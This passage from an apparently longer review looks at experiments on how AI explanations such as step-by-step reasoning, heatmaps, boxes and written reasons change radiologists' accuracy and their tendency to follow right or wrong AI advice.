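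Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The plain answer improved accuracy by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. Accuracy was 7.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than with the plain answer (*p* = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists recognise and correct the model's errors.

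However, the accuracy of the advice also differed between groups. GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was right in 80% of cases and its plain diagnosis in 75%, a difference of one case in 20. That one case can add up to five points to a reader's average accuracy, so it could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right (*p* = 0.016). But when the researchers kept only cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the format had no significant effect. Accuracy was then 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the plain answer and 77.6% without AI. These percentages imply that only eight cases remained, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

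Other adjustments gave mixed results. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for decision time, the length of the advice and the length of the radiologists' answers, the gain over no AI shrank from 12.2 points to 4.6. This may understate the benefit, because longer advice and more thinking time may be how step-by-step reasoning helps, and adjusting for them would then remove part of its effect. When they adjusted instead for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, the gain over no AI rose to 15.1 points, but the advantage over the plain answer was no longer statistically significant (7.0 points, *p* = 0.081).

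The radiologists' average accuracy is less informative than how often they followed right and wrong advice. The table counts only the first diagnosis in the list.

| Format | Followed when the diagnosis was right | Followed when the diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

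The ranges come from separate figures for correct and incorrect explanations. Step-by-step reasoning clearly did better than the list. Its advantage over the plain answer was that radiologists accepted correct diagnoses more often, but they followed wrong ones about as often with either format. This fits poorly with the claim that the reasoning helped them catch errors. The evidence is also limited, since only four of the 20 step-by-step diagnoses were wrong, and the wrong diagnoses in each format came from partly different cases.

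Errors in the reasoning didn't make readers less likely to accept a correct diagnosis either. They accepted 94.0% of correct diagnoses when the step-by-step explanation contained mistakes and 90.8% when it didn't. Radiologists who were checking each step should have accepted fewer when there were mistakes. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups, so a reader could do well in this experiment by agreeing with it more often.

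The cases also left out the first decision in judging a flag, which is whether anything abnormal is there, because the case descriptions could already include the imaging findings. One described a woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket on MRI, and masses in the liver on other scans. GPT-4 repeated these findings in its step-by-step reasoning and concluded that she had a melanoma of the eye that had spread. It could have written the same explanation without any images. The experiment therefore gives better evidence about reasoning from a written summary than about explaining a spot on an X-ray.

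### When a good reason supports a wrong diagnosis

In an experiment at Seoul National University Hospital, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases, first without help and then with suggestions and reasons from either GPT-5 or GPT-4o, assigned at random. GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases and GPT-4o in 27%. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* names Jiyoung Song as the team's leader, while RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* names Taehee Lee.

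The experiment can't show why one model was so much better. GPT-5 received radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o received the images themselves, so the models differed in both ability and input. But the weaker model gave the researchers many wrong suggestions to study, which Spitzer and colleagues lacked.

Better-written reasons made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change. If readers given mediocre reasons accepted 80% of correct suggestions and 30% of wrong ones, and these ratios described the effect of better reasons, readers given better reasons would accept about 84% and 42%. Because acceptance would rise much more for wrong suggestions, readers would become worse at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones.

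Two of the cases show that a highly rated reason can accompany either a correct or a wrong suggestion. In one, the model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, and its reason scored 5 out of 5 for quality. Three of the five readers were wrong at first, but all five ended up right. In the other, the patient had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, but the model suggested synovial sarcoma, a different tumour. Its reason scored 4 out of 5, and four of the five readers accepted the suggestion. Both reasons linked real features of the images to a named disease.

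More expert readers had roughly half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), and readers who were more confident in their own diagnosis also had lower odds (0.80). RT Medical reports that the cases came from a teaching collection and that readers chose from a list of diagnoses, so the rates may differ in ordinary work. Even so, the expertise finding is a problem for the view that written reasons mainly help inexperienced readers, because those readers were the most likely to accept a persuasive error.

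A model can also state its confidence in words or on a scale. In the Seoul experiment, higher model confidence was associated with better reader decisions (odds ratio 3.82), but this can help only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know" without losing points, while a confident error lost as many points as a confident correct answer gained. Human experts scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The leading models came much closer to the experts on plain accuracy. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Models trained specifically for medicine were among those that answered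 nearly every case and were often wrong with high confidence.

Written reasons are harder to judge when the model bases them on the radiologist's own description. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports on a brain MRI study led by Severin Schramm. In that study, the model was more accurate when it used descriptions from more experienced readers, but those readers gained less from its help. If a radiologist types "spiculated nodule, right upper lobe" and the model's written reason is that the spiculated margin suggests cancer, that reason may bring up a diagnosis she hadn't considered. It doesn't confirm that the margin is spiculated, or that the shadow is a nodule and not the end of a rib, because both came from her description.

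## How explanations change readers' accuracy

An explanation that makes readers more willing to agree with an AI system raises their accuracy when the system is right and lowers it when the system is wrong. An average over all cases can hide the harm. Suppose a reader accepts 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, and an explanation raises these figures to 90% and 60%. In an experiment where three-quarters of the advice is right, the share of cases the reader handles correctly rises from 75% to 77.5%. In a screening clinic where only 8% of flags are right, the share of flagged cases handled correctly falls from about 62% to 44%. Experiments therefore need to report results separately for right and wrong advice.

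Wrong advice can greatly reduce readers' accuracy. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggested BI-RADS categories that they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers chose the correct category for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. An explanation that exposed even some of the wrong suggestions would therefore be useful.

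### Boxes and typical examples

A 2022 experiment had 220 US physicians each diagnose eight chest X-rays with advice from ChestAId, a fictitious tool that researchers described to them as a deep-learning system that performed about as well as experts. A panel of radiologists had prepared the advice, which was right for six of each physician's cases and wrong for the other two, which were chosen at random. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, and most were still in training.

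The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see one of two kinds of explanation. The first was a box around the area that supposedly supported the diagnosis. The second was a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, shown next to the patient's own, with a sentence saying that the AI had found the two similar. The physicians read a short clinical history and opened the X-ray before the AI's advice appeared. They could then accept, edit or discard the AI's text.

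| Advice | Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Average time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Box | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 19.0 seconds |
| Right | Typical example | 617 of 723 (85.3%) | 22.7 seconds |
| Wrong | Box | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 19.6 seconds |
| Wrong | Typical example | 62 of 238 (26.1%) | 23.5 seconds |

With right advice, physicians who saw boxes did better in seven of the eight cases. With wrong advice, each format had better results in four cases, and the overall difference of 2.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). The experiment could also have missed a moderate difference, because it collected only a third as many answers with wrong advice as with right advice. Taken at face value, the figures favour boxes when more than a quarter of the advice is right, but in a screening programme a quarter or fewer of the flags are right.

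In one case, the patient had a broken rib, but physicians were wrongly advised that it was a "pulmonary nodule". Only 6 of the 27 who saw a box and 2 of the 31 who saw a typical nodule gave the correct diagnosis. The fracture was hard to see, since even with correct advice only 64% identified it with a box and 46% with a typical example. The groups are too small to rank the two formats, but most physicians clearly didn't correct the wrong advice.

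No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes or examples are better than advice alone. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a relevant experiment led by Susanne Gaube. Internal and emergency medicine physicians read chest X-rays significantly better after receiving AI annotations, but radiologists improved only slightly. That result applies to correct advice, so it doesn't measure over-reliance.

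### Simple trust and displayed confidence

The ChestAId study also measured "simple trust", which is how closely a physician's final diagnosis matched the advice, divided by the seconds spent considering it. Adopting the advice after ten seconds gives a high positive value, adopting it after a minute gives a low positive value, and quickly discarding it gives a negative value.

Boxes increased simple trust by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this measure as "reliance without verification", but physicians who agree quickly may still have checked the advice, since inspecting one boxed area is faster than comparing two whole X-rays. Faster checking is a less convincing explanation for the increase with wrong advice, because a proper check should have led more physicians to hesitate or disagree. However, when the advice was wrong, physicians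 were not significantly less accurate with boxes than without them, so the evidence that boxes cause over-reliance is suggestive at best.

The displayed confidence, a randomly chosen figure between 65% and 94%, also made a difference, but in opposite ways for radiologists and other physicians. When the advice was right, the non-radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only if the figure was high (80% or more), whereas radiologists did so only if it was low. The researchers suggest that the non-radiologists were easily swayed by a box shown with high confidence, while radiologists were especially sceptical of an example shown with low confidence.

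Alternatively, the readers may have been reacting to the pictures rather than the confidence figure. The researchers drew tighter boxes and chosen examples were more classic for the high-confidence advice, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. Neither the format nor the confidence figure significantly changed how useful physicians found the advice or how sure they were of their own diagnosis, so a hospital that asked its radiologists whether the boxes had influenced them would probably not detect the effect.

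The most important limitation is that three radiologists made all the explanations by hand, for both right and wrong advice. A radiologist justifying a wrong diagnosis will put the box on the most plausible place, so the explanations for wrong advice probably looked no worse than those for right advice. A real network might have highlighted a tube or the edge of the film. The experiment shows how physicians respond to well-made boxes and examples, but not whether they would notice odd ones from a real system.

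### When the explanation matches the advice

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) used explanations from a working network. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students trained to read chest X-rays, most of them not specialist radiologists. Each assessed four sets of 20 images, one with advice alone, one with advice and a Grad-CAM heatmap, one with advice and a written reason, and one with all three. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants said whether the finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present.

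The researchers told participants that each set came from a different AI model, but the same image classifier produced all the advice. They randomised the order of the sets so that practice and tiredness would not favour one format. The written reasons came from a text generator trained on sentences in radiology reports. It received the classifier's answer along with the image, so it was explaining a conclusion the classifier had already reached.

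Three experienced radiologists judged whether each piece of advice was right and separately rated how much of the information in its explanation was factually correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating, which gives four combinations of right or wrong advice with a higher- or lower-rated explanation. The last column applies them to the invented X-ray.

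| Combination | Advice | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | Right | Higher-rated | The spot is a nodule, and the text describes a round shadow in the right upper lobe |
| Confusing | Right | Lower-rated | The spot is a nodule, but the text puts it at the base of the left lung |
| Misleading | Wrong | Higher-rated | The spot is a rib end, and the text gives its size and position correctly but calls it a nodule |
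| Revealing | Wrong | Lower-rated | The spot is a rib end, and the text describes a second shadow that isn't there |

Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats; differences appeared only when the researchers analyzed right and wrong advice separately. With wrong advice, participants who saw text alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less than those who saw only a heatmap. In the misleading combination, text made participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong advice than no explanation did.

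The same willingness to agree helped when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. In those cases, accuracy with text alone was 6.6 points higher than with a heatmap alone and 5.7 points higher than with both. Overall, participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw text and 63.8% of the time otherwise. They liked text best, but it seems to have made them more likely to agree with the AI without making them much better at judging its advice.

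In the convincing and revealing combinations, where the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, participants were most accurate with both text and a heatmap. Their accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with a heatmap alone. Kayser and colleagues conclude that participants could combine the text and heatmap to recognise when the AI was right or wrong. For example, a reader might notice that the text describes the left lung while the heatmap highlights the right.

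Explanations were more likely to reduce accuracy in the confusing and misleading combinations. Heatmaps lowered it by 4.9 points, and text and heatmap together lowered it by 3.9 points, though the second drop was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). Some of the effects lost significance after correction for multiple comparisons, but the advantage of the combined format when explanation and advice matched remained significant.

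Participants' ratings give some further support to the idea that a poor heatmap can reveal an AI error. When participants correctly disagreed with the AI, they found a heatmap more useful the lower the radiologists had rated it, but this was not true of text explanations. A hot spot in an obviously wrong place may be easier to recognise as a warning than an error in a fluent sentence. However, participants gave these ratings after deciding and may have been justifying their answers.

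Participants also took longer when they were given more explanation. They needed an average of 36.0 seconds per X-ray with advice alone, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Over a list of 100 X-rays, showing both would take about 12 minutes longer than advice alone. On average, participants spent no longer on poor explanations than on good ones.

The experiment can't show how often each combination would occur in a hospital, because Kayser and colleagues chose images that spread the ratings evenly. Normally, explanations of wrong advice contained much less correct information. Explanations that reveal an error are therefore more common than the experiment suggests, which makes explanations more useful. But the participants were mostly not radiologists, and a specialist might notice more errors or need the help less.

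### A fall from 36% to 18% in mammography

The most favourable result for heatmaps comes from *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026). Six breast radiologists in Milan read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, between March and June 2024. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, they read first without AI, then with its recommended BI-RADS-like categories, and finally with Grad-CAM heatmaps as well.

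The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category, enough to matter but not enough to look absurd. In half of the readings of these altered cases, radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding, and the researchers counted it as automation bias when they followed the altered advice. In the other half, radiologists made a first assessment before seeing the recommendation. Here the researchers counted changes from a correct first assessment towards the wrong advice, which they attributed to anchoring.

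| Altered recommendation shown | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reader's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After a first assessment | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Both error rates fell by about half. The two least experienced radiologists improved the most, and their automation bias fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. But even the two most experienced still made biased decisions in about one in six cases with altered advice. On mammograms with unaltered advice, accuracy was 86.2% unaided and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps.

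The fixed order of the sessions could explain some or all of the fall. Every radiologist saw the heatmaps in the last session, on her third reading of the same mammograms. A month makes it harder to remember an image, but a radiologist may well remember an unusual cancer or a case she had struggled with. She had also spent a session with a system whose advice was wrong in at least 30% of cases, which would give a careful reader good reason to trust it less the next time. Kayser and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the order. The Milan researchers could have given heatmaps to half of the readers in the second session and to the other half in the third.

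The study's errors may also have been easier to spot than real ones. The researchers created them by changing the model's recommendation after it had been produced, and AuntMinnieEurope mentions no matching change to the heatmaps. If the heatmaps were left unchanged, they still showed the basis for the original recommendation, and a reader might have noticed that a raised category did not fit a faint, scattered heatmap. Real errors lack this clue because the same computation produces both the wrong category and its heatmap.

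However, a mismatch of one category would often be hard to see, because Grad-CAM maps for a benign and a suspicious mass can look the same. Filippo Pesapane, who led the study, writes in AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows where but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. If the heatmaps contained so little information about the category, the order of the sessions is the more likely explanation.

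Some of the apparent automation bias may also have been ordinary disagreement. Radiologists often differ by one BI-RADS category, so a reader could choose the altered category without being influenced by the AI. The first, unaided session could provide a baseline by showing how often each reader chose the same wrong category, but AuntMinnieEurope does not report that figure.

The odds of automation bias were lower with heatmaps than with AI alone, but the size of the difference is unclear. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 0.38. The reported adjusted odds ratio is 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.71, which excludes the raw value. Adjustment can change an odds ratio, but the press report doesn't explain why it changed this one so much.

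The study had six readers from one centre, half of the mammograms in the test set showed cancer, and the AI's error rate was far above that of a product in use. The researchers therefore describe the findings as a controlled demonstration, not an estimate of bias in ordinary screening. The fall may be real, but this design can't show that the heatmaps caused it.

Recording whether readers looked at the heatmaps would be a simple addition. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, hid their heatmaps behind a button and measured how often and for how long each reader opened them. If heatmaps protected the radiologists in Milan, the benefit should be larger on cases where they studied the heatmap. If they improved by a similar amount on cases where they ignored it, that would suggest practice or growing distrust was the cause. The 2023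 study could not test a real network's heatmaps, though, because a senior radiologist had drawn the ones it used.

### Why the results conflict

The results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the experiments compared different things. The ChestAId researchers compared two explanations with each other, Kayser and colleagues compared explanations with plain advice, and the Milan team compared a session that used heatmaps with an earlier one that didn't. A box could be better than a typical example but no better than plain advice.

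The task also matters, because heatmaps can help more with finding an abnormality than with naming it. They don't always help with finding one, though. Kayser and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Tang and colleagues in which maps showing the location of lung nodules and masses did not improve radiologists' detection of them on chest X-rays. The invented case also involves detection, whereas readers in the Milan experiment had to grade how suspicious a mammogram was, which a heatmap hardly addresses.

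Explanations may protect readers only if they look wrong when the advice is wrong, which would account for much of the remaining conflict. This also fits the odds formula, because an explanation that looks equally good with right and wrong flags has a likelihood ratio of 1. The ChestAId result is consistent with this too. Radiologists had made plausible explanations for both right and wrong advice, and neither format kept many readers from following the wrong advice.

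Kayser and colleagues' results for heatmaps also fit, since heatmaps helped when their quality matched that of the advice and did harm otherwise. The Milan result would fit if the heatmaps visibly conflicted with the altered categories, but judging that requires seeing the heatmaps for those cases.

An explanation that looks wrong helps only if the reader notices the problem and acts on it. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* study by asking 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, sometimes with predictions from deliberately biased models. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points, and adding heatmaps reduced the loss to 9.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Unbiased predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them.

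The heatmaps in that experiment were supposed to help clinicians recognise the bias, but most of the clinicians were not radiologists and may not have known which hot spots were irrelevant to the diagnosis. Readers can also overlook errors in text explanations. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study did not seem to check each step of the reasoning, and participants in Kayser and colleagues' experiment often went along with lower-rated reasons.

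The word "only" also makes the hypothesis too strong. A box around the end of a rib looks like a reasonable explanation for a nodule flag, yet by showing a radiologist where to look, it may lead her to follow the rib, recognise the shadow and reject the flag. In the ChestAId case of the broken rib, slightly more physicians recovered from the wrong advice when shown a box than when shown a typical nodule. The difference could easily be due to chance, but its direction is consistent with boxes sometimes helping in this way.

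A better version of the hypothesis accounts for both how often the explanation looks wrong and how often the reader notices. Suppose the explanation looks wrong for 40% of false flags and 10% of true ones, and the reader notices half the time. The explanations would then lead her to reject 20% of false flags and 5% of true ones. Among the 1,080 screening flags in the earlier example, she would reject about 198 of the 990 false flags and four or five of the 90 true ones. If she noticed only a tenth of the time, she would reject about 40 false flags and about one true one.

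This example treats each true flag she rejects as a missed disease, although she might still find the disease herself. It shows why developers need two separate measurements. A more faithful heatmap doesn't help readers who don't recognise a suspicious hot spot. Training readers doesn't help either if wrong flags come with ordinary-looking heatmaps, which the chest X-ray audit by Chapagai and colleagues suggests is common.

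### When there is no flag to explain

Readers can also make mistakes because the AI missed a disease and drew no mark. In July 2026, *Radiology* published an experiment in which radiologists read 60 mammograms, first without AI and then with it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 cases with false-positive marks. On the missed cancers, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (about ten of the 14) to 39% with it (five or six), according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

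Eye-tracking showed that the radiologists looked less often and for less time at these cancers when the AI had not marked them. On cases with false-positive marks, their gaze barely changed. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on wrong AI prompts in mammography, reports average fixations of 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 seconds without.

Case-level explanations can't prevent radiologists from missing cancers that the software fails to flag, because there is no flag to explain. They could make these misses more likely if good explanations of other flags persuade the radiologist that the system has analyzed the whole image thoroughly. System-level information about which cancers the software tends to miss is more useful for this problem.

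The AI's threshold for flagging a case also affects readers' accuracy. In a test where half of the women had cancer, breast radiologists read mammograms with and without AI set up for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. With AI, their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Some readers were much more likely than others to withdraw a correct suspicion because the AI had not flagged the case. *Automation bias in action* recommends considering such misses when choosing a threshold, though a lower threshold would produce more false flags.

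### Reading before or after the AI

One way to reduce the AI's influence is to have the radiologist record an opinion before she sees its output. On the invented X-ray, she would write "probably the end of the first rib" or "nodule, needs CT", and only then see the box and the score of 0.82. If she had already noticed the spot, she would learn from the flag that the network had picked out the same place. If she had not, she would know that any suspicion she then had began with the software.

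In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested how the timing of AI advice affected 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They also found it less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first did not make them slower overall.

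Reading an image before seeing the AI's output makes a radiologist less likely to follow bad advice, but she may also hold on to her own mistake when the AI is right. Where most flags are wrong, this resistance will usually prevent more errors than it causes, which makes it beneficial if all errors count equally. The balance is less clear if one missed cancer matters more than many unnecessary follow-up tests.

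A study of British radiographers shows how strong this resistance can be. For *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) recruited 12 radiographers with extra training in interpreting and reporting X-rays. Each assessed 18 examinations of the arm, shoulder or hand. They gave their own diagnosis, then saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and then saw whether the AI had classified the examination as normal or abnormal.

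The radiographers disagreed with the heatmaps 45.8% of the time on abnormal examinations but agreed with the AI's yes-or-no answer on 86.7% of examinations. Only two participants said the AI's output would change their decision. Those who agreed more with a heatmap also trusted the system more, which suggests they judged the explanation by their own first opinion. That is sensible when the first opinion is right, but a reader whose first opinion is wrong will distrust a correct heatmap.

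Rainey and colleagues could not measure whether this resistance was good for patients. The X-rays had no independent diagnoses, so they used the radiographers' most common answer as the truth. If the radiographers all missed a fracture, an AI system that found it would be counted as wrong. The participants also only said whether they would change their minds, and no patient depended on their answers.

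The Milan experiment gives less reason to expect much benefit from having radiologists read a case before they see the AI's advice. With AI alone, they followed altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before making their own assessment. When they saw it afterwards, they moved from a correct assessment towards wrong advice in 33.9% of cases. The difference was four cases out of 180 with AI alone and one case with heatmaps.

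But the two percentages measure different things. A reader can make the second kind of error only if her first assessment was right. If 86% of first assessments were right, as on the unaltered cases, then readers started with a correct assessment in about 155 of the 180 readings and abandoned it in about 39% of those. The first percentage includes readers who would have chosen the wrong category without advice. A fair comparison would count wrong final answers in both arrangements and subtract those that readers also gave unaided.

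How firmly a reader commits to her first opinion also matters. The ChestAId physicians looked at the X-ray before they saw the advice but did not have to write anything down, and when the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of their diagnoses were still wrong. A quick look may leave a reader without a definite opinion to defend. The Milan radiologists made an explicit first assessment but still often gave it up, perhaps because moving by one category feels like a minor correction rather than a change of diagnosis.

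Pesapane and colleagues nevertheless recommend that the radiologist read the images and write down her impression before she sees the AI's output. If the software stores her first impression, the AI's output and her final decision, the hospital can compare all three with later scans and biopsies and count how often the AI led her to correct a mistake and how often it led her to abandon a correct answer.

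## How much detail radiologists ask for and use

In most experiments on explanations, researchers decide what readers see. A radiologist at work can ignore an explanation or switch it off, so its effect also depends on whether she wants it and has time for it.

### What radiologists say they want

*Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 26 radiologists and 20 residents (doctors training in radiology) from one university's hospitals. The senior group was made up of the radiologists with more than ten years' experience, about 14 of them. Respondents selected what would make a model explainable to them.

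| What would make a model explainable | Residents | Senior radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that focus on relevant image features | 70% | 86% |
| Heatmaps | 65% | 79% |
| Standard radiological terms and scoring systems | 0% | 86% |

Radiologists who choose the most popular answer want the network to use the right evidence. That is not really a type of explanation, because a display can at best show them whether the network did so.

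About 12 of the 14 senior radiologists chose standard terminology, such as the BI-RADS categories for breast images, but none of the 20 residents did. This gap is hard to explain because residents learn these systems too. Some residents may not have recognised them in the survey's broad wording, "Standardized Radiological Terminology and Classification Systems".

Counterfactual images were the least popular option overall, at 33%. Unfamiliarity may be part of the reason, because about half of the respondents had little experience with machine learning. Clinicians who have used counterfactuals can like them. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews an experiment on chemotherapy prescribing in which 41 practitioners found counterfactuals and examples easier to understand than other explanations.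 But that system worked with tables of patient data, where a counterfactual can be a single changed number, which takes less time to compare than an altered X-ray.

In Ketabi and colleagues' survey, 42 of the 46 respondents said they needed explainability to trust a model. Yet most also said a model without explanations could still have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. When judging a model's output, they ranked its performance first, its confidence second and the quality of its explanations third. Radiologists may therefore want explanations partly because they lack good evidence of performance. The survey did not offer confidence as a type of explanation, so it can't show whether respondents would have preferred a confidence score to a heatmap.

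In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts, mainly in Thailand. All the radiologists had used AI for chest X-rays daily for four years. They considered a heatmap and a confidence level for each finding essential, although one said she cared only a little about the confidence level.

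Some radiologists also wanted the system to give the reason for a flag or the suspected type of lesion, such as a calcified nodule or a soft-tissue mass. Others asked for system-level information, including sensitivity, specificity and the findings the software handled poorly. The AI experts wanted to add more, such as short written reports and details of the training data.

Many of the radiologists' requests were about layout. They wanted to switch the heatmap on and off with one click, see the AI's image at the same size as the original, and know which finding each coloured area referred to. One radiologist found it annoying when the software produced a separate heatmap for every tiny finding. Another warned that the label "TB" can mislead when the system has no access to the patient's history.

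The radiologists had already learned from experience some of what an explanation is supposed to show. They recognised recurring false flags on nipple shadows, ECG leads and bone, and rechecked the findings that the software often got wrong. A radiologist with this knowledge may need only a box around the flagged area to dismiss a false flag. A new colleague might need more help, and so might the experienced radiologist after a software update changes the pattern of errors.

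The interviews can't show what the radiologists do at work. Several said they read the X-ray and form an opinion before consulting the AI, but nobody observed them. Each also had her own hospital's product in mind, so two who asked for "more explanation" may have been used to quite different displays.

### The best-rated format and wrong diagnoses

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 people to rate nine conditions from 1 to 5: eight kinds of explanation and no explanation. They describe the participants as physicians, but 15% were medical students and only four people (12%) worked in radiology. The table gives average ratings for five of the nine conditions.

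| Format | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box and written report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

The box with a report came first on all four measures. A heatmap alone did worse than no explanation on three of them, which seems to contradict the demand for heatmaps in the survey and the interviews. But most participants here were not radiologists, and they rated particular examples. A radiologist who asks for a heatmap may only want to know where to look, and a box shows that more clearly. The speed ratings are also opinions, because the researchers did not report how long participants took.

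More material did not always improve ratings. When a chatbot conversation replaced the report beside the box, the rating for use in practice fell from 3.88 to 2.64, which was also the rating for no explanation.

Each participant also saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis in each format. Across all formats, participants trusted half of the incorrect ones. Even with the favourite format, 32% of the diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. False diagnoses were most common with heatmaps, but each format had only one incorrect case, so a single difficult X-ray could have changed the ranking of the formats.

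One of the paper's sample explanations shows how text can expose an error. The AI's diagnosis is atelectasis, but the report describes a small pneumothorax and lungs that are "otherwise clear". A reader who compares the two will see that the report doesn't support the diagnosis. The ratings can't show how many readers would make that comparison.

### Three depths of explanation for one task

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked ten radiologists from eight British institutions to stage lung cancers, or determine how far they had spread, with a simulated AI system. TNM staging describes the main tumour (T), the lymph nodes (N) and any spread to distant parts of the body (M). PET-CT combines a CT scan with a map of where the body takes up a radioactive sugar, which many tumours absorb strongly.

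Ten radiologists each staged three patients, with a different type of explanation for each patient. For each one, they gave their own answer, then saw the AI's recommendation and then the explanation, and could revise their answer after seeing each. Nine of the ten gave usable rankings of the three types.

| Explanation | What it could reveal | Median usefulness (1 to 5) | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|
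| Heatmap of the patient's scan | The AI had missed a lesion or marked something harmless | 3.5 | 6 |
| Plot of features the AI had learned across patients | The AI was using a poor general criterion | 4.0 | 1 |
| Decision tree with the staging rules | The AI had gone wrong at a particular step | 4.0 | 2 |

Most of the radiologists preferred the heatmap, although it had the lowest median score for usefulness. It was quick to read and matched how they usually search for lesions. It could show that the AI had mistaken normal tissue for a tumour, but not why the AI had assigned the patient a particular stage. The decision tree could explain the staging, and its steps resembled the radiologists' own reasoning, but in the interviews they said it took more mental effort and might be too detailed for simple cases. The researchers did not measure mental effort directly.

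The plot was the least popular, partly because its abstract format was hard to read. But it revealed that the simulated AI relied on an oversimplified rule about distance from the main tumour, which was a serious weakness. Participants often blamed such flaws on the explanation instead of the AI, so an explanation can be rated poorly because it correctly exposes bad reasoning.

Across about 30 assessments, only one radiologist changed a stage after seeing an explanation. The explanations may still have been useful, since a radiologist whose first answer was right should keep it. The heatmaps and decision trees affected confidence only when the radiologist and the AI disagreed. In Ketabi and colleagues' survey, 16 of the 20 residents and 10 of the senior radiologists said they would study a model's explanation if the model disagreed with them.

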